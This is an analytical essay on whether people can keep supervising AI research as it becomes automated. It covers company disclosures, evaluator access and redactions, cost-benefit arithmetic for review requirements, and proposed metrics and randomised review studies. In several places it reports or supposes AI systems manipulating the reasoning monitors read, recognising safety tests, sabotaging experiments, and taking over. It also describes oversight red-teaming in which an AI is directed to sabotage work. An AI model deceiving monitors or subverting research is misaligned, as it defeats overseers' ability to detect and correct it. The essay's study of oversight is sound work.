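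Interviewees most often worried that a few people would gain too much power and that progress would speed up out of public view. These concerns are not quite the same as a company's own staff losing track of the work. But 17 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep more of their best research systems for internal use, where only insiders could supervise them. A professor predicted that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Academics were generally more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies.

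Participants disagreed about whether regulators should set red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One complaint was that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger. For example, "No model may train its successor without human approval" is concrete, but a company can comply by having someone sign a form. "No runaway self-improvement" describes the danger, but nobody could say on which day a company crossed that line. Almost all participants preferred measures that would make companies more transparent.

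### What leaders want done

Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They do not put a probability on catastrophe. They argue that the stakes justify preparing now, because an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months, would move faster than governments normally make policy. They want policymakers to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society to adapt to one.

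Much of the first task concerns supervision. Companies might have to tell governments and outside auditors how they decide to expand their internal use of AI systems that do research, which high-stakes decisions those systems take part in, and how people oversee them. Chan, Winter and colleagues also acknowledge that slower progress could delay medical cures by years or decades.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives his reasons as loss of control, misuse and serious economic disruption. He did not seem to expect a large sacrifice, writing that "progress will still seem fast".

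Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. The Swedish outlet Dagens PS reported in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* that the company said its call for a slower pace applied to models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon. This position is consistent with the essay, but it depends on somebody recognising such a model in time to slow down.

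OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI should advance only as fast as confidence in its safety allows. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he wants to combine stronger safeguards with coordinated slowdowns, and that he thinks the companies' voluntary rules may eventually have to become mandatory standards. He does not call for a halt, partly because more capable models could help find security weaknesses and detect rogue agents.

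Pachocki expects the limits of monitoring to increasingly hold back AI development, because models are getting better at manipulating the reasoning that monitors read. He wants an automated researcher to work on alignment while people remain involved in the self-improvement process. His view of the danger is close to the advocates', but he is more hopeful than they are that AI can help address it.

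President Trump is worried about China and gives more weight to the drawbacks of slowing down. His administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to NDTV. Others doubt the warnings. Dagens PS reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of them might be publicity as Anthropic and OpenAI both move toward stock market listings. That is a fair reason to discount what the companies say about themselves, but it doesn't apply to academics such as Hinton and Bengio, who are not reported to have shares to sell in either offering.

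### Probabilities of automation and of catastrophe

Some of the most quoted figures are about how soon AI will do all the research, not whether that ends badly. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the same company, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to Dagens PS. Clark's figure is not a probability of catastrophe, so it can't be compared with Hubinger's as a measure of risk.

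To turn a forecast of automation into a forecast of catastrophe, one needs a second probability:

chance of catastrophe through full automation = chance of full automation × chance of catastrophe if it happens

With Clark's 60% chance of full automation, the risk of catastrophe from it is 0.6% if full automation leads to catastrophe one time in 100, and 12% if it does so one time in five. Two people can therefore agree about how fast AI research is becoming automated and still give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of 20.

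Buck Shlegeris, the AI safety researcher who defended METR's findings, comes closer to giving both numbers. Rodriguez reports that Shlegeris sees about a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence within a year, and thinks AI systems would then probably take over. If "probably" means at least 50%, his estimates imply at least about a 17% chance of a takeover from this route alone.

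It is uncertain whether full automation would lead to superintelligence so quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues measure the feedback with r, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. The estimates rely on limited historical data, and the frictions that Chan, Winter and colleagues list make the second condition hard to meet.

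Even a reliable probability of catastrophe would not be enough to determine how much supervision is worth, because human review during development can reduce only part of the risk. Hubinger's figure covers every way AI might kill everyone, including deliberate misuse of a well-understood model and deception by a model that careful reviewers had approved.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

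Suppose that required human review costs 1% of everything at stake in the development of AI, whether or not a catastrophe happens. Let p be the chance of losing everything without the review, and e the share of that risk that the review would remove. The review then pays for itself if

p × e > 1%

The review is worthwhile only if it lowers p, the chance of losing everything, by more than one percentage point. If p is 10% without review, the review has to remove more than a tenth of the risk, and if p is 2%, more than half. If p is below 1%, even a perfect review isn't worthwhile.

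The 1% figure is invented, and how much a delay loses depends partly on how far ahead one looks. If all of AI's benefits arrive a year late, someone who gives equal weight to each of the next 100 years would count about 1% of them as lost. Someone who considers only the next 20 years would count 5% as lost, and someone who considers thousands of years would count almost none. People who care mainly about those alive today can therefore reject a delay that others would consider trivial, even if both groups agree on the probability of catastrophe.

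The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions. The fall in risk is measured in percentage points, and the cost as a percentage of everything at stake.

| Case | Fall in risk | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk, review removes 30% of it | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| 10% risk, review removes 5% of it | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 2% risk, review removes 30% of it | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| As in the first row, but only companies that cause a third of the risk comply | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
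| The same, and the other companies' risk rises by 15% | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

In the second row, a company's reviewers approve work they do not understand. The company still has most of the delay but gets little of the protection, so a badly designed requirement could be worse than none. A skeptic who believes dangerous models will fool their reviewers expects careful review to give little protection too, and so can accept Hubinger's 10% and still oppose the requirement.

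Skeptics who blame speed for the risk also expect reviewers to catch little that matters, but they consider slower development safer, and review slows development. For them, some of what the table lists as a cost is a benefit, although a direct limit on speed would slow development more reliably.

### If rivals do not comply

When some companies ignore the review requirement, review removes less risk, but those companies also avoid its drawbacks. Review remains worthwhile as long as its benefits and drawbacks shrink together, which is why the fourth row still shows a gain. The result changes when customers, staff and investment move to the companies that skip review. In the last row, this shift makes those companies 15% more dangerous, which is enough to cancel the whole benefit.

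Anthropic has given this kind of reason for refusing to act alone. When it dropped its pledge to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). Fortune reported in June 2026 that the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in more than one country stopped under the same conditions.

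The argument is sound if careless companies gain from others' caution, but nobody knows how much they gain. A rival already working as fast as it could might not become more dangerous when Anthropic slowed down. It might even slow down too if it had been relying on Anthropic's published methods. Because every company can make the same argument, all of them may keep working faster than they would like. Mandatory standards of the kind Pachocki describes would deal with this within one country, but only an international agreement could address Trump's concern about China.

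### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's share-sale filing shows how one company describes this choice to investors. The company published the filing on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

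Reuters saw a version of Anthropic's document before the company made it public. In it, Anthropic anticipated "Powerful AI" that could run for weeks with little or no human intervention, The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports. The company also acknowledged that models may recognise its tests, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that, according to the document, models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training that may go unnoticed until after release. Together, these statements suggest that Anthropic plans to give its models more independence while admitting that it cannot fully check them.

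Anthropic's S-1 filing is blunter about competition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the core business plan is "closing the loop" and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic's June essay had used the same phrase for a future stage in which agents could build and train models. Mowshowitz also takes from the filing that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

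Companies include warnings in their prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the mention of extinction is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's leaders think it is. The statement about competition is more informative. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, Anthropic has told investors that its success depends on the development that would make human supervision hardest.

Reviewers' wages are unlikely to be what stops Anthropic from supervising more. According to Observer, the company has $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. One percent of that would pay 1,000 reviewers about $700,000 each. Delays would cost it much more. Dagens PS reports that new models drive use of Anthropic's services, and that many of its largest customers have no long contracts and could leave. AI shares also fell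 sharply on Wall Street after Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, so investors seem to expect caution to cost them money.

Shareholders would also reach a different break-even point from the public. Suppose that a year of careful review lowers Anthropic's market value by 5%, loses society 1% of what is at stake, and reduces the chance of losing everything by three percentage points. The public gains from this, but an investor who looks only at the share price gives up 5% to avoid an expected loss of 3%. According to Observer, Amodei and his six co-founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so they could overrule such investors if they chose to accept a delay.

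### What the proposals would require and cost

The IDAIS red line against self-improvement without human approval is, on paper, the least burdensome proposal, but the burden depends almost entirely on what counts as approval. A signature takes a minute and removes very little risk. Requiring the person to understand the work first makes the rule much more useful, but could hold up thousands of changes a week unless the company limits the rule to large decisions.

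Comprehension audits would define what people have to understand. A team that failed one would have to stop the affected work, and a team that failed repeatedly would also lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw releases based on that work. Staff could appeal. Bodkin and colleagues expect a modest burden because auditors would examine only a sample. The audit meetings would probably take little time, but staff would have to spend far more time keeping up with their agents' work in case an auditor chose it, and most of the benefit would come from their doing so.

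The computing cap and waiting period that Lifland and co-authors (2026) propose would instead limit the process itself. A waiting period before a new model may do AI research delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the old model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, three months of work with the old model would take two and a half months with the new one, so a three-month wait sets research back by half a month. If the new model would double the speed, the same wait sets research back by a month and a half. The rule therefore causes the longest delays when a model is a big advance, which is also when people have the most to check.

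The effect of a cap on computing power is harder to predict. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe mixed evidence about whether research needs proportionally bigger experiments as models grow. A cap would slow progress considerably if it does, but automated researchers could still make a lot of progress if small experiments are informative enough. A cap also wouldn't help people understand the research that continued.

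Embedded outside evaluators would interfere least with the work. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argues in his reply to METR, which ETV Bharat reproduces, that more access gives reviewers a clearer view of the situation. The main drawbacks for the company are the staff time required and the risk that commercial secrets leak. But evaluators who have no power to intervene reduce risk only if somebody acts on what they find. If the company can also redact their evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's, governments and the public will find it harder to insist on action.

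| Proposal | Main cost | Main weakness | If rivals ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on self-improvement without human approval | Almost none for a signature, long delays if approval requires understanding | People can approve what they do not understand | A strict version puts the company behind |
| Comprehension audits that can halt work | Staff time spent understanding agents' work | Staff may understand the work and still miss a hidden flaw | The company loses some speed but keeps its expertise |
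| Computing cap and a wait before new models do research | Slower progress, especially after a big advance | Does not require anyone to understand more | The company falls behind, and rivals may gain the most |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Access, staff time and possible leaks | No power to stop the work unless somebody grants it | Almost no loss of speed |

The costs in the last column probably explain why Anthropic has committed on its own to evaluators but wants the rest of the industry to join any slowdown. Cost also explains why almost all of Field and colleagues' interviewees could support transparency while disagreeing about red lines. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and thinks evaluators would reduce it by a fiftieth, should still accept them if they cost less than 0.02% of what is at stake. She should reject audits or a waiting period that cost 1% of it, unless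 the evaluators' findings raised her estimate of the risk.

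## What evidence would decide between the two views

Evaluators' findings can settle part of the dispute only if advocates and skeptics would have predicted different findings. Both sides expect AI to do more of the research next year, so another rise in that figure would not help to decide between them. How far an observation should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it was on one view than on the other:

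new odds = old odds × (chance if advocates are right ÷ chance if skeptics are right)

Suppose someone finds the two views equally plausible. Advocates give an 80% chance that serious defects found late will become more common over the next year, and skeptics give 40%. If they do, her odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the advocates, and if they don't, 3 to 1 in favour of the skeptics.

| Observation | What advocates expect | What skeptics expect | Do data exist? |
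|---|---|---|---|
| Serious defects found only after the work is in use | More per thousand changes as people read less | No increase, or a fall | No public count from a frontier company |
| Time from a fault to a person noticing it | Longer, especially for serious faults | Shorter, thanks to automated monitoring | Single incidents, such as the July attack on Hugging Face |
| How much AI speeds up safety research compared with capability research | Capability research pulls ahead | The two keep pace | Human effort on safety at OpenAI, but not what AI adds to it |
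| Staff able to explain their work without AI help | Fewer, above all where AI leads | Most still can, or defects stay rare even if they can't | None |
| Faults that people catch and AI reviewers miss | Many, some of them serious | Few and mostly minor | Indirect evidence from open-source code |
| High-stakes decisions that AI makes in practice | More, with people confirming them | People still decide, and sometimes overrule the AI | No public record |
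| AI acting against the research process | Outsiders or chance bring it to light | Monitoring catches it early | Known incidents, but no regular count |

The skeptics in the table expect people or AI tools to keep supervision adequate. People who think the danger comes from the speed of AI development could agree with the advocates on every row, so testing their view requires comparing cases where the pace is the same while supervision varies.

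The indirect evidence on missed faults comes from a study that METR's *Notes* summarise. Maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. People evidently object to things that automated tests let through. But no AI reviewer had checked these changes, and a maintainer may reject working code for being clumsy.

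OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. The added effort is good news, but it does not show that safety research is keeping up with capability research. If AI triples the output of an hour of capability research but raises the output of an hour of safety research by only half, capability output triples with no extra hours, while safety output grows by a factor of 2.7 even with 77% more hours.

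Some figures fit both views. OpenAI estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the software that runs finished models. Monitoring a training run is a form of supervision, so a skeptic can conclude from the 79% figure that AI can take over some of the supervision, while an advocate can conclude that people will soon stop monitoring the runs.

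### What a company could count

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for research automation, several of which would fill gaps in the table. The metrics vary widely in cost and in how early they would give warning.

Records of how AI is used in high-stakes decisions are among the easiest evidence to collect. A company would record, for example, what part AI played in each decision to start a training run, and outside researchers could help design staff surveys. The share of decisions that AI shapes can rise before anything goes wrong, so tracking it could give early warning. That share is hard to interpret by itself, though. If managers followed the AI's advice on all 40 such decisions in a year, the advice may have been excellent, or the managers may have been unable to judge it. The company would also need to record how often managers overruled the AI and why.

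Researchers' time is another of the more feasible metrics, although tracking it takes special software and some staff will dislike having their hours logged. The hours mean little unless compared with the amount of work to check. If a team doubles its reviewing from 200 hours a week to 400 while its output grows eightfold, each change gets a quarter as much review time as before. A list of what AI agents have permission to do is about as easy to compile, and it shows what they could damage before any damage occurs.

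It takes more effort to count the incidents in which AI acts against the research process, for example by sabotaging an experiment. Someone has to investigate each suspicious record and decide whether the agent subverted the work or misunderstood it. The count also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, so a company that reports none may have well-behaved agents or poor monitoring.

Retrospective studies of defects are the most expensive of these metrics and the most informative. Investigators sort known defects by severity and work out how long each went undiscovered and how much people and AI had each reviewed the work containing it. This would show directly whether work that people did not review turned out worse. But investigators can only study defects that someone has found, so a decline in supervision can look like progress because fewer defects are found.

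Suppose that every serious defect has the same chance of coming to light in each month, and that discovery takes T months on average. Then

share found within t months = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If a company takes 12 months on average to discover a serious defect, it will have found 22 of every 100 such defects three months after they arise. If people read less of the code and the average rises to 24 months, it will have found only 12. Its records will then show about half as many recent defects, even though the code is no better. To avoid this, the company would have to search a random sample of changes of the same age every quarter, equally thoroughly each time, which adds to the cost.

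A faster test, which Chan and colleagues call oversight red-teaming, doesn't require waiting for a real case. The company directs an AI to sabotage an experiment and checks whether its normal supervision catches the attempt. METR's *Featured Research* describes an exercise of this kind that METR carried out on Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents in March 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such tests mostly measure automated defences, not whether people understand the work. A company could adapt them by switching off the automated alarms in some trials and seeing whether the staff noticed anything. The trials would have to look real, because an AI monitor that recognised a staged attack might be more vigilant than usual. METR reported in November that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of alignment from tests of ability, often because the surroundings look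 fake.

Bodkin and colleagues make the more basic complaint that nobody has said what value of these metrics would mean too much risk. Chan and colleagues suggest reading them in combination, and would be concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also became more common. That is a sensible warning sign, but a company under pressure can decide that the rise was small. It could commit itself in advance, for instance by giving agents no new permissions while serious faults take more than a month to notice. The choice of a month would be somewhat arbitrary, but the limit could still be useful.

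### Comprehension audits as a measurement

Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits as a check that can stop work. The audits could also measure how many staff can explain what they have made, a figure no frontier company now reports.

Independent auditors follow the research as it happens and choose a contribution to examine. A contribution is any work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. It can be any size and may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results has to answer for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

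After studying the contribution, the auditors question these people in a meeting that Bodkin and colleagues compare to a thesis defence. Nobody may consult an AI during the meeting. An auditor might ask why the team trusted one run and discarded another, or what the code does when a file is missing.

| Depth expected | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Thorough understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team carried out the work |
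| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis behind them |
| No more than the rest of the industry knows | What happens inside the model, and the root causes of its behaviour |

The auditors then grade the group's collective understanding against a minimum standard.

Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to pick important contributions. That makes sense for a gate, but the failure rate would describe only the important work, not the company's work as a whole. Picking some contributions at random would fix this, although the estimate would still be rough. If 3 of 30 randomly chosen contributions failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. If all 30 passed, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

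A failed audit would show that the people who approved a contribution could not have made an informed decision about it. It would not show that the contribution has a defect, or that an AI reviewer would have missed one. It also would not show that AI is to blame for the failure, because engineers also forgot or misunderstood systems they had written entirely themselves. To test that, a company would need to audit some older, human-written work for comparison, preferably while the people who wrote it still work there.

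Passing an audit would be limited evidence too. Staff will study harder when they expect an audit, so the results would overstate how well people understand the work at companies without audits. A team can also explain a design well but miss a flaw that a person or an AI system deliberately hid.

Skeptics could accept a high failure rate if the work that failed turned out to be as sound as the work that passed. To find out, the auditors should track both groups and compare their defects a year later. Even a large difference would be open to doubt, because the hardest research is probably both the hardest to explain and the most likely to go wrong. A fair test has to choose at random which work people examine closely.

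### A randomised study of review

A company could compare levels of supervision within its own research, since nobody can find two companies that differ only in supervision. It would pair AI-written changes that come from the same agent, affect the same part of the system, and are similar in size and purpose. It would then randomly assign one change in each pair to deep review, in which an engineer reads the change until she can explain it unaided, and the other to light review, in which she looks at the summary and test results. Both changes would also go through the company's usual AI review.

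Deep review takes longer, so the company would hold each lightly reviewed change until its deeply reviewed partner was ready and merge both at the same time. Any difference between the groups would then come from the review, not the pace. Six and twelve months later, investigators who do not know which review each change received would search both groups equally hard and count the serious defects.

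The study would have to be large. Suppose, as in the illustrative team, that one change in 1,000 has a serious flaw and that deep review catches 70% of such flaws. Suppose also that light review catches 10%, and that the later search finds everything that is left. A standard approximation for rare events gives the number of changes needed in each group:

n = 7.84 × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²

Here a and b are the rates at which serious flaws survive light and deep review, and 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If a is 0.9 per thousand and b is 0.3 per thousand, each group needs about 26,000 changes. The investigators would expect about 23 serious flaws in the lightly reviewed group and 8 in the deeply reviewed group. A team that can review 400 changes a week would need 65 weeks. If the later search found only half of the remaining flaws,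 the study would have to be twice as big.

Assigning whole contributions to one kind of review or the other would be more practical. If one contribution in 50 has a serious flaw, about 1,300 per group would be enough, although each contribution would take far longer to review.

The result would probably understate what people lose by not reading changes at all. An engineer who closely examines half of the changes learns how the system works, so she notices something odd in the other half more quickly. Her skills would also stay fresh during the study. And a company might refuse to give its riskiest changes only a light review, and the study would then leave out the changes that matter most.

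A study of this kind would probably not observe a catastrophe. It would measure c in the earlier formula for risk, the share of dangerous flaws that people catch, but provide almost no information about D, the chance that a missed flaw ends in disaster. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the 15 or so additional flaws in the lightly reviewed group would cause a catastrophe in about one of every 65 such studies. A company could run the study for decades and see only ordinary bugs. The flaws that people catch might also differ in kind from those that could cause a disaster, so extrapolating from one to the other would still take judgement. In discussing how to measure automation, Toner and colleagues similarly note that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

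The advocates' first premise is that human supervision now catches dangerous flaws that would otherwise get through. If a quick human look backed by AI review caught at least as many serious defects as deep human review, the case for making people read more code would lose most of its support. A company could then use its engineers' time to decide whether to trust the next model, a task where AI is a worse substitute for them.

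How much a null result would prove depends on its precision. If the investigators found 20 serious defects in each group, the data would be statistically consistent with anything from light review nearly halving the number of defects to light review nearly doubling it. That would rule out the threefold difference in the example, but people could still be preventing almost half of the serious defects. A null result would also show little about deliberate sabotage unless the investigators had planted some.

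### What redaction and self-reporting do to the evidence

Only an AI company could run this study, and only its staff and invited guests could check the result. Existing evidence has the same problem. Toner and colleagues say that what the public knows about research automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

When reporting is voluntary, companies choose which figures to release, and differences in those choices can be mistaken for real differences between the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google to argue that common forecasts of AI progress are far too fast. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI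 found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one that showed a near doubling at Anthropic. The two companies may really differ, but the public can examine OpenAI's result in more detail than Anthropic's, so it is hard to know how much of the contrast is real.

Companies can also simplify what they tell the public. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. METR, which had access to the private version, agrees in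 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The evaluators say that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was open to several interpretations. Readers who can't see that evidence can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did, so they can be no more confident in the conclusion than they are in METR. Anthropic removed information that it thought could help other developers go faster, so the most persuasive evidence of a speed-up is probably missing. Mowshowitz infers that the published case is weaker than the one METR has.

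METR also needs the cooperation of the companies it examines. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of the assessment during the work. The co-author declined, and METR disclosed the offer. Under METR's revised policy, anyone in that position would now have to withdraw from the project. Another weakness, reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, is that the companies choose who reviews them.

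Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that trust in evaluators is not enough, because people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't inspect. Unlike financial auditing, AI evaluation has no settled rules for deciding whether a system might undermine human control, so an evaluator's verdict without the evidence gives other researchers very little to correct or build on.

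### Which questions about supervision need answers

METR's October assessment was mainly about speed. It came closest to addressing supervision when it distinguished work that AI does on its own from work in which AI assists people. The public would also need to know how long serious faults go unnoticed, which decisions people still make based on their own understanding, and whether staff could explain a randomly chosen piece of work.

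On 14 October, METR proposed terms for outside assessments that would help answer these questions. According to Reuters, they include private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of access. Private interviews matter most for supervision, because an engineer is more likely to admit that she no longer reads the code if her manager is not in the room. Timely publication also matters, because a finding about how people supervised one model may be out of date by the time the next one is released.

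Anthropic has since accepted part of this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR has access much like an employee's and will publish the results of its own risk assessments. Reuters reports that six people from METR have office space and company computers, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need the company's approval to publish.

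With this access, METR could answer most questions about supervision if it chose to ask them, but existing standards would not require it to ask. A voluntary checklist for evaluators described by Bodkin and colleagues does not call for access to the development process, the code or the people who built the system. A more demanding scheme gives auditors months of access and the authority to interview staff about how the company's processes work in practice, but not the authority to test whether staff understand the research.

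Secrecy is also harder to justify for data on supervision than for data on research speed. A rival that learned how Anthropic had accelerated its research could copy the method, but it would gain very little from learning that 10% of audited teams had failed to explain their work. Anthropic would have other reasons to hide that figure, such as avoiding embarrassment and not worrying investors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals. Publishing only totals would protect individual companies, but it would also hide a single company that had stopped supervising its agents.

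OpenAI goes further than its competitors on disclosure. It says the law should require AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, and an employee quoted in *Research acceleration the view inside OpenAI* asks other companies to release similar data. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report. It would take regular reporting to show whether faults were taking longer to notice, because a subpoena could reveal only what the company knew at one moment.

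Even complete access would require people who know what to look for. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Much of the evidence on supervision requires less specialised expertise, because a company's own records already show when each change was made, who approved it, and when someone reported a fault.
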